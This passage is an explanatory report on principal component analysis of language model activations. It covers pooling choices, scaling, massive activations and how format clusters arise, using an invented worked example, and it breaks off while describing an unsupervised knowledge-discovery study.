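# Principal component analysis of language model activations: what clusters, orderings and structureless plots show

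## From text to a coloured scatter plot

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for reducing measurements with many dimensions to a few. It finds the direction along which the data points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called principal components (PCs), and the first two or three serve as the axes of a plot. Karl Pearson described the idea in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, write that it became widely used decades later, when electronic computers made it feasible to analyse data sets that were not trivially small.

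A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers study with PCA to learn how the model organises information. They give the model a few hundred texts, record one list per text, use PCA to plot each list as a point, and colour the points by something they already know about the texts, such as whether they are prose or code, simple or complex, or about springs or gases. Sometimes the colours form clusters, sometimes they line up in order, and often they mix. The conclusions that each outcome supports depend heavily on how the researchers got from the texts to the plot.

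### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector, an ordered list of numbers. Within a model, all these vectors have the same length, which is 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Meta's LLaMa-7B. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers are a point on a sheet of paper.

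Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers (26 of them in Gemma 2 2B). In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each token position separately. Each of these two parts adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In this report, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

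A 20-token sentence in LLaMa-7B, which has 32 layers, yields 640 residual-stream vectors if researchers record one per token per layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded six vectors per token per layer, including the outputs of attention and the perceptron before they were added to the residual stream. A scatter plot with one dot per text needs one vector per text, so researchers usually choose a layer and then either keep the last token's activation, since attention can bring information there from all earlier tokens, or average over the tokens, which is one form of pooling. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses bare templates such as "In the year 1776" as prompts for Gemma 2 2B and keeps only the last token's vector after each layer.

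The first two of the 2,304 numbers are a poor choice of axes because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. On that account, a single coordinate has no meaning by itself, so anyone looking for structure has to look for directions that combine all the coordinates, and PCA is the easiest way to find some.

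### Three tags and one law

A tag is a label that the researcher gives a text. Three of them matter here. Format is the form of the writing. Complexity is some stated measure of how involved the content is. Law is the relation that governs the situation described, and Hooke's law for springs makes a convenient specimen because it is so short. Here it is in four formats:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
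| Prose | The pull needed to hold a spring stretched is proportional to the stretch. |
| Equation | F = kx |
| Code | `def pull(k, x): return k * x` |
| Table | Stretch (cm): 1, 2, 3. Pull (N): 2, 4, 6. |

These four are about the same law but have almost no tokens in common. The table does not state the relation, so it has to be inferred from the numbers, which rise by 2 newtons per centimetre.

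The researcher can vary complexity while keeping Hooke's law fixed by changing the number of arithmetic operations in the formula. The formula for one spring has one multiplication. Two springs side by side also require an addition, F = (k₁ + k₂)x, and two springs hooked end to end require four operations in total, F = x·k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂). The longer formulas also take more tokens, so complexity and length rise together unless the researcher deliberately separates them.

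### What PCA computes

The recorded activations form the rows of a matrix $X$, with $n$ rows (one per text) and $p$ columns (one per dimension). *Representation Geometry*, a week of material from a Northeastern University course on the inner workings of language models, describes the method in four steps: centring the data, taking a singular value decomposition, reading off the components, and projecting the data onto them. The version that uses the covariance matrix is longer but shows more clearly what the method optimises.

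Centring means subtracting from each column its average, so that the cloud of points has its middle at zero. Call the result $X_*$. The covariance matrix is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1} X_*^{\top} X_* ,$$

a $p \times p$ table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. For any direction, written as a vector $a$ of length 1, the variance of the points along that direction is $a^{\top} S a$. PCA asks for the $a$ that makes this as large as possible. With the constraint that $a$ keep length 1, calculus (a Lagrange multiplier) turns the question into

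$$S a = \lambda a ,$$

so $a$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, is exactly the variance along $a$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is PC1, the next is PC2, and they all stand at right angles to one another. A text's position on the plot is its row of $X_*$ multiplied by the first two or three of these vectors. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

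A small example with six points in a plane shows how PCA works. The documentation for *PCA* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses the points (−1, −1), (−2, −1), (−3, −2) and their mirror images (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2). Their mean is already zero. The variances are 5.6 and 2.4 and the covariance is 3.6, which gives eigenvalues of 7.94 and 0.06. PC1 points along (0.84, 0.54), so the point (3, 2) has the PC1 coordinate 3 × 0.84 + 2 × 0.54 ≈ 3.6. PC1 explains 99.2% of the variance, so replacing each point with its PC1 coordinate loses very little.

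With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has almost 17 million entries, so software usually avoids building it and uses the singular value decomposition $X_* = U L A^{\top}$ instead. The columns of $A$ are the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, and the squared diagonal entries of $L$, divided by $n-1$, are its eigenvalues. Jolliffe and Cadima derive this equivalence and a property that makes PCA useful for plotting. Of all two-dimensional planes, the one spanned by PC1 and PC2 gives the smallest total squared distance between the points and their projections.

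Their example is a set of 88 fossil teeth from a fissure in a Welsh quarry, with nine measurements each. PC1 explained 78.8% of the variance and corresponded to overall size. PC2 explained 16.7% and contrasted length with height and width. A plot of these two components therefore showed over 95% of the variation. In it, a compact group of teeth stood apart from a looser one, and palaeontologists interpreted the two groups as different animals. PCA worked well here because there were few measurements, all in the same units, and the widest differences happened to be the interesting ones.

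### Spread is not meaning

PCA does not use the tags to choose the axes. The scikit-learn function accepts labels, but its documentation describes that argument only as "Ignored". The colours are added after the axes have been computed. This is a strength because a clean separation by format then reflects a large difference in the activations themselves.

PCA ranks directions by spread alone, so a two- or three-dimensional plot preserves "the most important structure", as Northeastern's course page puts it, only if that structure is also the widest, which it often isn't. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures how much variance lies along a truth direction, a direction in activation space that a trained classifier uses to tell true statements from false ones. On three of five tasks, at layer 25, the truth direction held between 0.5% and 1% of the variance, while the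 widest direction perpendicular to it held 28% to 36%, so PCA would have ranked truth far from the top. On another of the tasks, the truth direction held 13.6% and the widest perpendicular direction only 8.5%. Whether a plot shows the truth direction can therefore depend on the set of texts, even when the model stays the same.

PCA is also limited because it relies on the covariance matrix, which records how pairs of coordinates vary together and discards every other feature of the cloud's shape. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three data sets that have identical principal components: a plain oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a set of dots that trace the outline of a dinosaur. These are easy to tell apart on a two-dimensional scatter plot, but nobody can look at a cloud in 4,096 dimensions, so the researcher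 sees only its projection onto the top components.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of models, notes that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, whereas the features inside a model correlate and partly overlap. It cites benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. These results concern the use of PCA to find particular concepts. Few methods match it for a first look at the largest differences in a set of activations, and it needs no tuning.

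### Centring, scaling and sign

Two researchers can run "PCA" on the same activations and get different plots, because the preparation differs.

Centring is standard, and scikit-learn does it automatically, but Ning and colleagues skip it on purpose to keep the zero of activation space at the zero of the plot. Without centring, PCA maximises the mean squared distance from zero instead of the variance. If the whole cloud sits far from zero, the first axis mostly points from zero towards the cloud, so it describes what all the texts have in common. Jolliffe and Cadima report that centred and uncentred analyses often agree more closely than one would expect, so the remaining axes may change little.

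Scaling has a larger effect, which can be harmful or helpful. In ordinary statistics it usually means dividing each column by its standard deviation, so that switching from centimetres to millimetres does not change the components. This is a bit odd for activations, because it depends on the individual coordinates, which would change if the space were rotated. Researchers in this field more often rescale each activation vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and removes its size.

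A small study by Lee (2026), *When Language Describes the Impossible*, shows how much this can matter. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B, another Google model, 85 statements such as "This sentence is false" and asked it to classify each as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. He recorded the last token's activation, ran PCA separately at four depths and coloured the dots by the label he expected. At layer 12 the first two components explained 94.3% of the variance, about as much as for the fossil teeth, and PC1 alone explained 92.2%. But PC1 correlated with the length of the activation vector at 0.99995, so in practice the horizontal axis measured vector length. When Lee scaled every vector to length 1, PC1's share fell to 26.1%. Overall size was useful to know for the teeth, but here it obscured the differences between labels.

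Gemma is not unusual in this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports PC1's share at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, over 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The share is 5% for the token vectors before the first layer, rises to 59% at layer 2, stays above 90% from layer 3 to layer 7, and drops to 6% after the model's final normalisation step, which rescales each vector. In copies of the model with random weights, it stays around 4% to 5% throughout. So training creates the dominant direction, and the drop after normalisation suggests that the length of some vectors contributes a lot to it. Ning and colleagues found such vectors in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, where the first token of a sequence has an extremely long vector through the middle layers. They often drop that token before plotting, because a few outliers can compress all the other points into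 a dot.

The sign of an axis is arbitrary. If $a$ solves the eigenvector equation, so does $-a$, and the software may return either. A plot with prose on the left and code on the right is therefore the same result as its mirror image. When a researcher compares plots from successive layers after fitting PCA separately at each one, as Lee did, a cluster may jump from left to right between layers 12 and 13 only because the sign flipped. The axes are also different directions at each layer. One remedy is to fit PCA once and project other sets of activations onto the same axes, which the software of Ning and colleagues supports.

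### Points and centroids

So far each dot has represented one text. Many published plots instead show one dot per tag value, the centroid, which is the mean activation of all texts with that tag. Averaging removes most of the variation among those texts, so the plot looks much tidier.

The plot also becomes a different kind of evidence, partly because the tags now affect the PCA result. The researcher has used them to decide which activations to average, so PCA on the centroids captures only differences between tag values and cannot show whether other differences are larger.

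After centring, $k$ centroids add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and all $k$ fit in $k-1$ dimensions. Two centroids always lie on a line and three in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot of three complexity levels explains 100% of the variance among the centroids regardless of the model. The percentage is more informative with more levels. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) averaged activations by bracket depth, the number of brackets still open at a given token, from 0 to 10. Eleven centroids could need ten dimensions, but in all three models they tested, one component held more than 90% of the variance at middle to late layers.

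Even then, each dot is an average over tokens. Bassi and Tomar note that such a result is necessary but not sufficient for individual tokens to lie near a line. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the bracket depth of single tokens from activations, and it was right for only 53% to 57% of tokens it had not trained on. Chance was about 9%, so the activations carry some information about depth, but a plot of eleven well-placed centroids doesn't show how often the probe gets a single token wrong.

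The two approaches can be mixed. Ning and colleagues fit PCA to all their activations but plot only averages, to reduce clutter. One can also fit the axes to centroids and then project every text onto them. The points used to fit the axes may differ from the points plotted, so a reader needs to know both.

### An invented example with 720 texts

A made-up data set, in which every quantity is known, shows how these pieces work together. It covers 6 laws, 4 formats and 3 levels of complexity, with each of the 72 combinations written in 10 different wordings, for a total of 720 texts. We assume that the model gives each text an activation in 4,096 dimensions, and that this activation is the sum of four parts: a shift for the format, a shift for the complexity, a shift for the law, and random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. We also assume that the three kinds of shift use perpendicular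 directions, which may not be true of real activations.

The four format centroids lie at distance 10 from the centre and are equally far from one another, so they form a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Their variance is 10² = 100, which by symmetry splits evenly into 33.3 per dimension. The complexity levels sit at −6, 0 and +6 on a line, so their variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. The six law centroids lie at distance 5 from the centre and are also equally spaced. Six such points need five dimensions, so their variance of 25 comes to 5 in each. Noise adds a variance of 1 in each of the 4,096 dimensions. The total variance is 100 + 24 + 25 + 4,096 = 4,245.

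| Components | What the tags contribute | Variance of each | Share of total, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 to PC3 | format | 34.3 | 0.81% |
| PC4 | complexity | 25 | 0.59% |
| PC5 to PC9 | law | 6 | 0.14% |
| PC10 to PC4096 | nothing | 1 | 0.02% |

These are population values, the ones that an unlimited supply of such texts would give. With only 720 the measured shares would shift.

A plot of the first three components shows four round clusters, one per format, with centres 16.3 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. If the same dots are recoloured by complexity, each cluster contains an even mixture of three colours. If they are recoloured by law, each contains an even mixture of six. The plot separates the dots only by format because the complexity and law shifts are perpendicular to all three axes.

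The activations still encode the law, even though the plot doesn't show it. Any two law centroids lie 7.7 units apart (5 × √(12/5)), and the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew the direction from Hooke's law to Ohm's law could therefore separate the two laws' texts at the midpoint with fewer than one error in ten thousand. Complexity levels are about as easy to separate, since neighbouring levels are 6 units apart. A researcher who looked only at the 3D plot would conclude that this model's activations encode format but not physics, which is false by construction. This is a good reason to take measurements in the full space, as *Representations in Motion* (2026) does when it computes similarities. *Representations in Motion* also includes PCA plots for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but states that they are "only for visualization".

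The plot with the four perfect clusters explains about 2.4% of the variance (103 out of 4,245). Jolliffe and Cadima mention a rule of thumb, which they call subjective, of keeping enough components to reach 70%. The figure here is so low because noise of size 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions adds up. A typical text lies 64 units from the point where its tags alone would put it, several times the distance between formats. But hardly any of that noise falls along any one axis, so the clusters stay separate. In Lee's layer 12, by contrast, two components explained 94.3% of the variance and mostly displayed vector length. Explained variance measures how much of the total spread a plot shows, and it is a poor guide to how much the plot shows about the tags.

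In real activations, the variance is concentrated in fewer components than in the invented data. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) looked at six models with around 5,000 dimensions, scaled the activations to length 1 and centred them, and found that 30 components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance. In the invented data the figure would be a little over 4%. This concentration hardly makes a tag easier to see. Only format obscured complexity and law in the example, but in a real model the top components may also reflect topic, position in the text, vector length or an unexpected outlier.

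A two-dimensional plot of the same data shows the tetrahedron from an arbitrary angle, because the three format components tie at 34.3 and PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes within their space. The tetrahedron looks like a square from some angles. If the view is along one of its edges, two formats overlap and the plot has three clusters.

PCA separates the laws when it is run on their centroids. Each centroid is the average of the 120 texts for one law. Every law has the same mixture of formats and complexities, so the effects of both cancel exactly, and the six centroids differ only because of law and noise. However, even if law had no effect, noise alone would leave the centroids about 5.3 units from their common centre, slightly more than the true distance of 5. Texts left out of the averaging are needed to tell whether the separation reflects law or only noise.

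The order of the components also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. If the extreme complexity levels are at −8 and +8 instead of −6 and +6, complexity has a variance of 42.7 before noise and becomes PC1. Complexity also becomes PC1 if the levels stay at −6 and +6 but the equations, code and tables are removed. The format shift is the same for all 180 remaining prose texts, so centring removes it. Complexity then moves from PC4 to PC1, and the laws move up to PC2 through PC6. The plot now shows some of the physics, which it did not before, even though the 180 activations have not changed.

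## What one point stands for: tokens, sentences and paragraphs

In the invented data set, each text had a single activation. With a real model, the researcher must choose how to get one vector from a text's many tokens, and different choices can produce quite different plots of the same texts.

In a token-level plot, each dot represents one occurrence of a token, so the word "spring" gets a new dot every time it appears. In a sentence-level or paragraph-level plot, each dot represents a whole sentence or paragraph. A paragraph's vector can be the average of its token vectors or of its sentence vectors. Averaging sentence vectors gives a five-word sentence as much weight as a fifty-word one.

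### What a token's activation can depend on

In models that generate text, an attention mask blocks information from later tokens. At every layer, the activation of token $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$.

In the sentences "The spring snapped." and "The spring dried up.", only "The" comes before "spring", so the model computes identical activations for "spring", although the first is a coil and the second a source of water. The two dots therefore coincide in a token-level plot. The model may well distinguish the two senses, but only from the third token on.

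Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first represents the sense of "spring" (positive for a coil, negative for water), and the second represents everything else. Last-token pooling keeps the final token's activation, $h_T$. Mean pooling averages the activations of all $T$ tokens, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$.

| Sentence | Activations in order | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
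| The spring snapped. | (0, 1), (0, 2), (4, 1), (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (1.75, 2.25) |
| The spring dried up. | (0, 1), (0, 2), (−4, 1), (−4, 1), (−3, 5) | (−3, 5) | (−2.2, 2) |

The last tokens differ by 6 on the first number and the means by only 3.95, because the means include two tokens at which the sense was still unclear. But the last tokens have the same second number only because both sentences end in a full stop. Without its full stop, the second sentence would end in "up", at (−4, 1), and the last tokens would differ by 4 on the second number for a reason unrelated to springs.

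### One token or an average

Developers of embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search, face the same trade-off. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) lists their solutions. SGPT weights tokens by position when averaging, LLM2Vec and NV-Embed let attention run in both directions, and Qwen3 Embedding keeps the causal mask, uses the last token's vector and trains the model to make that vector useful. Retraining isn't much help to someone who wants to study a model as it is.

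The last token can be a poor summary of a long text. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much changing an earlier token can change the last token's vector. The limit is proportional to a single number that measures the earlier token's influence on the last one, and this number can shrink rapidly with depth. In the paper's sentence-similarity tests, last-token vectors performed much worse as the input grew longer.

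*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as hedging and academic tone, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each rule, a linear probe had to distinguish passages with the concept from passages without it. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. The best rule, a hierarchical average, scored 0.780, and the last token scored 0.764. The first token was among the worst, as expected, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. On six moderately difficult concepts, the gap between the hierarchical average and the last token was larger, 0.042 to 0.113, and the last token's score also varied more between models. However, a probe can use every dimension, so even with the best-scoring rule, the concept might not show up in the first two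 principal components.

Another option is to add something after the text and record the activations there. Every text can then end in the same token, which comes after everything it has to summarise. BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions, was trained with a special token for this purpose. As Agarwal notes, text-generating models have no equivalent from training, so researchers have to use an instruction instead.

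Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in an image caption, let it write 128 tokens and averaged their final-layer activations. They did this for 1,024 captions and compared the similarities among the resulting vectors with those among the corresponding images in a vision model. Agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical structure, was 0.410 for the generated tokens and 0.184 for the prompt's tokens. Averaging improved agreement only for the generated tokens; the average over the prompt was no better than the best single tokens near its end. This is a little at odds with Agarwal's result, but separating two classes with a probe is a different test from comparing the similarity structure of a whole data set. Averaging over generated tokens also means that each dot partly represents what the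 model wrote about the caption.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared four ways to represent a word that the tokeniser has split into pieces: the first piece, the last piece, the mean over the pieces and the mean over the whole sentence. The mean over the pieces gave the most consistent results across models and prompts.

### How the method can move the best layer

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, found that the extraction method can also change which layer looks most meaningful. They tested eight models on 5,000 common nouns. In each trial, a model received one noun and 16 others and chose the two most closely related to it. After 313 trials per noun, every noun had appeared with every other. They counted nouns as similar if their patterns of choices were similar, then correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between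 the nouns' activations, which measure how nearly two vectors point the same way.

When Schiekiera and colleagues took a noun's activation from one fixed prompt, such as a question about the word's meaning, the correlation peaked about 30% of the way through the layers. It peaked at about 72% when they averaged the noun's activations over 50 natural sentences. In the early and middle layers, the mean correlation was 0.47 for the fixed prompts and 0.31 for the averages. They suggest that natural sentences dilute the word by mixing its senses and topics. The causal mask probably contributes too, because it lets a noun's activation depend only on the noun and the words before it. In the question about meaning, those earlier words are the same for every noun, so only the noun itself can make the activations differ. In natural sentences the earlier words also vary, and averaging over 50 samples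 may not remove their effect.

The study is correlational and did not use PCA. Still, a plot of only layer 10 of a 32-layer model would be close to the peak for one method and far from it for the other.

### Position, and the strange first token

A plot can also show differences that have little to do with meaning, such as a token's position. Ning and colleagues isolated the effect of position by averaging the activations at each position over book passages and over the middle layers. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 for LLaMa-7B, and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components. GPT-2's positions formed a helix, with a clear pattern in every pair. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, so position is part of its input.

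LLaMa-7B instead rotates vectors inside attention by an amount that depends on position. In its plots, early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappeared in the later components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether the rotation produces the tail or whether activations become more alike as more text precedes them. Averaging activations into centroids hides how large the position effect is compared with differences in content.

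The first position differs from the others because the token there tends to produce a very long vector. Ning and colleagues gave the models each vocabulary token as a one-token text, and the vast majority of LLaMa's tokens produced very long vectors. The effect therefore doesn't require the special marker that normally opens LLaMa's input.

Some years earlier, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) had reported the consequences in four older models, where one to five "rogue" dimensions dominated cosine similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one of 768 dimensions accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed without the top dimension explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. The rogue dimensions responded particularly to full stops and to the first position. In the last layers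 of GPT-2 and XLNet, they had means far from zero and large variances, and centring removes only the means.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to a few individual values, which it calls massive activations. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The massive activations in this model occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while in Mistral-7B they also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "and".

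When Sun and colleagues set four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the values to their averages over 100 texts left accuracy unchanged. So the model depends on these values, but they contain almost no information about the particular text. Timkey and van Schijndel had found that removing the rogue dimensions from the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions. The two results are compatible if the values have their effect in the middle layers, since Sun and colleagues changed them where they first appear.

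### Where the long vectors come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can recognise a first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention at that position applies the same linear operation in every text. This operation turns the token's vector towards a particular direction, and one or two early perceptron layers amplify the component along that direction, roughly in proportion to its square. The resulting spike of huge values persists in the residual stream until a late layer adds their opposites. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens had this spike in the first position. Full stops and newlines can develop it too, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

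Researchers are still working out the trigger. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a single number in the input to the relevant perceptron. The effect also depends on how a model normalises its vectors. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text about as well as without it.

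Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one long vector is enough to create a dominant component. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the text's token matrix satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other vectors line up with the first. If the first of 20 vectors is 100 times as long as each of the others, then $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 19 in units of an ordinary squared length. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the first component of an uncentred PCA then holds at least 99.8% of the total. To test the cause, the researchers removed the first layer's perceptron output for the first token of LLaMA3 8B. Its vector stayed within twice the length of the others,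 and the dominance disappeared.

### How a spike turns into text length

Mean pooling can turn this spike into a measure of text length. If the activations in the spring sentences had a third number, equal to 600 for "The" and 0 for every other token, its mean would be 600/4 = 150 for the first sentence and 600/5 = 120 for the second. One extra token would move the sentences 30 apart, while the difference in sense would still be 3.95. Over many texts, PC1 would mostly track $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Equations are usually shorter than their prose versions, so the two formats could separate along PC1 even if the model did not represent format.

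Last-token pooling avoids this, but punctuation can distort the result. Of the four versions of Hooke's law in the first section, only the prose one ends with its first full stop. The equation and the code have no full stops, and the table's first one comes earlier, after the third stretch value. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, the point for the prose version should therefore lie far from the other three because of its final full stop.

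### Remedies and what they cost

A quick first check is to compute the share of the variance that lies in the single largest dimension. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) ranks nineteen text encoders by this share. If it is very large, there are several remedies.

Dropping the first token's vector from the analysis loses little, because it contains nothing about the rest of the text. The token itself should stay in the input, since otherwise the next token becomes the first and develops the spike. In models where punctuation also spikes, it is safer to discard unusually long vectors than to discard vectors by position. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest value changes more often from one layer to the next in the hybrid models it examines than in a model with ordinary attention,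 which is another reason to select by length.

**Scaling vectors to length 1** has different effects before and after averaging. If we scale every token's vector first, the spike separates the two spring sentences by only 0.05 (1/4 minus 1/5), while the sense separates them by 0.86. If we average first, each sentence's vector consists almost entirely of the spike, and after scaling, the other tokens contribute roughly their sum divided by 600. That sum grows with the number of tokens, so sentence length still affects the result. Scaling also discards the vectors' own lengths, but this may matter little in the many current models whose attention and perceptron layers receive normalised inputs. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that very large lengths then have little direct effect on what those layers compute. Spike tokens still point in nearly the same direction after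 scaling, so they may form their own cluster in a token-level plot.

**Standardising each dimension or removing the top components** targets the rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested both against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best overall, while removing the top seven components failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removal is also risky when nobody knows what the components contain. In the invented data set of 720 texts, removing the first three components would erase all the variation due to format.

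**Matching last tokens** means ending every text with the same token or phrase. This controls the token's identity, but a final full stop may still spike in a text where it is the first full stop and not in a text where it is the second. A longer closing phrase fixes that but changes the context, and the noun study shows how much context can matter.

**Regressing out position or length** means predicting each coordinate from it and keeping the remainder. A straight-line fit removes little of a helix, and the spike in a mean-pooled vector varies with $1/T$, not $T$. Subtracting the average activation at each position works for any shape but requires many texts that reach that position. Regressing out length also removes part of anything else that rises with length, as complexity often does. Matching the texts by length beforehand is safer, but it is difficult when one format is naturally much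 shorter than another. For seven of the concepts in *PoolBench*, Agarwal built pairs of passages that differed by at most 25 tokens.

### Why a pattern may appear at only one unit

The two senses of "spring" have different points at the sentence level, even though they share the same point at the token "spring". Averaging over tokens can also reveal a difference that is hard to see in individual tokens. Suppose that every token of a code text shifts by +0.5 along some direction and every prose token by −0.5, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The two sets of tokens overlap heavily, but the mean of 100 independent tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the two groups of text means are ten standard deviations apart. Tokens in a real text are not independent, so averaging helps less in practice.

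Averaging can also erase a pattern. If token activations move around a circle as position increases, the mean over a full turn lies at the centre, so a plot of paragraph means shows no circle.

A paragraph that moves from springs to gases may have a mean activation halfway between the two topics, where none of its sentences lies. A few dozen such paragraphs would connect the spring and gas clusters on the plot, and a reader could easily mistake this for a gradual transition inside the model.

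## Clusters by format

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to points outside the group. Of the three tags, format is the most likely to produce clusters, because texts in different formats share few tokens. The meaning of these clusters depends partly on how separate the formats are, which researchers measure in several ways that can give conflicting results.

### Measuring separation

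The silhouette score measures separation in any number of dimensions, not just the two or three on a plot. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to the other texts with the same tag, and $b$ its average distance to the texts of the nearest other tag. The text's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} ,$$

and the average over all texts is the score for the tag. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when a text is about as far from its own group as from the next one. It is negative when texts lie closer to another group than to their own.

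In the invented data set of 720 texts, the silhouette score for format is about 0.86 in the three-dimensional plot but only about 0.02 in the full 4,096 dimensions. The score drops because noise in all those dimensions puts two texts of the same format about 91 units apart, while two texts of different formats are only slightly farther apart, at 92.5. The formats are still cleanly separable in the full space. Assigning each new text to the nearest format centroid would classify almost every text correctly, because a text's noise adds almost the same amount to its distance from all four centroids. A low silhouette score in thousands of dimensions is therefore weak evidence against the clusters on a plot.

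That assignment test is an example of held-out classification, in which the researcher fits a classifier on some texts and scores it on others. Scoring on held-out texts is essential because, with more dimensions than texts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training texts under any labelling, even a random one. The choice of held-out texts also matters. If the training set includes the prose version of a problem and the test set includes its table version, a classifier for law can score well by recognising the particular problem.

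Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, took precautions against both problems. They wrote 653 prompts in six framings each, for example as a formal record or as a request to a supportive adviser. They then trained probes on the activations of several chat models to predict whether a model's reply stayed restrained or read more into the user's state of mind. They kept all six versions of a prompt on the same side of the split and used a control with shuffled labels to measure the chance level. When they tested the probes on a framing left out of training, balanced accuracy was roughly 0.72 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs in the prompt also did well, so surface wording accounted for a substantial part of the result.

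Such a baseline would be hard to beat when the tag is format, because counting equals signs, brackets and numerals is enough to sort the four versions of Hooke's law. High accuracy for format is therefore close to guaranteed and reveals little about the model. The size of the format difference relative to other differences is more informative.

Two groups can also have different means while overlapping heavily. Suppose that the means of 360 prose texts and 360 code texts differ by half a standard deviation along some direction. This difference is 6.7 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a cut at the midpoint sorts only 60% of the texts correctly. The texts look like one cloud when plotted individually, even though a plot of only the centroids shows two well-separated dots.

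### What follows from a format cluster

When a plot of the first components separates the texts by format, then format, or something that accompanies it such as length or the final token, is one of the largest sources of variation at that layer, for that set of texts and that pooling method. The activations may still encode the content, and the model may later handle all the formats in the same way.

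In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can easily dominate the first component. They were testing methods for finding out what a model knows without labelled examples. For each film review in a standard data set, they wrote two prompts that were identical except that one called the review's sentiment positive and the other negative. They ran both through Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and recorded activations at layer 30 of 80. They standardised the activations for the "positive" and "negative" prompts separately, which removes the average effect of the label, and then subtracted one activation in each pair from the other.

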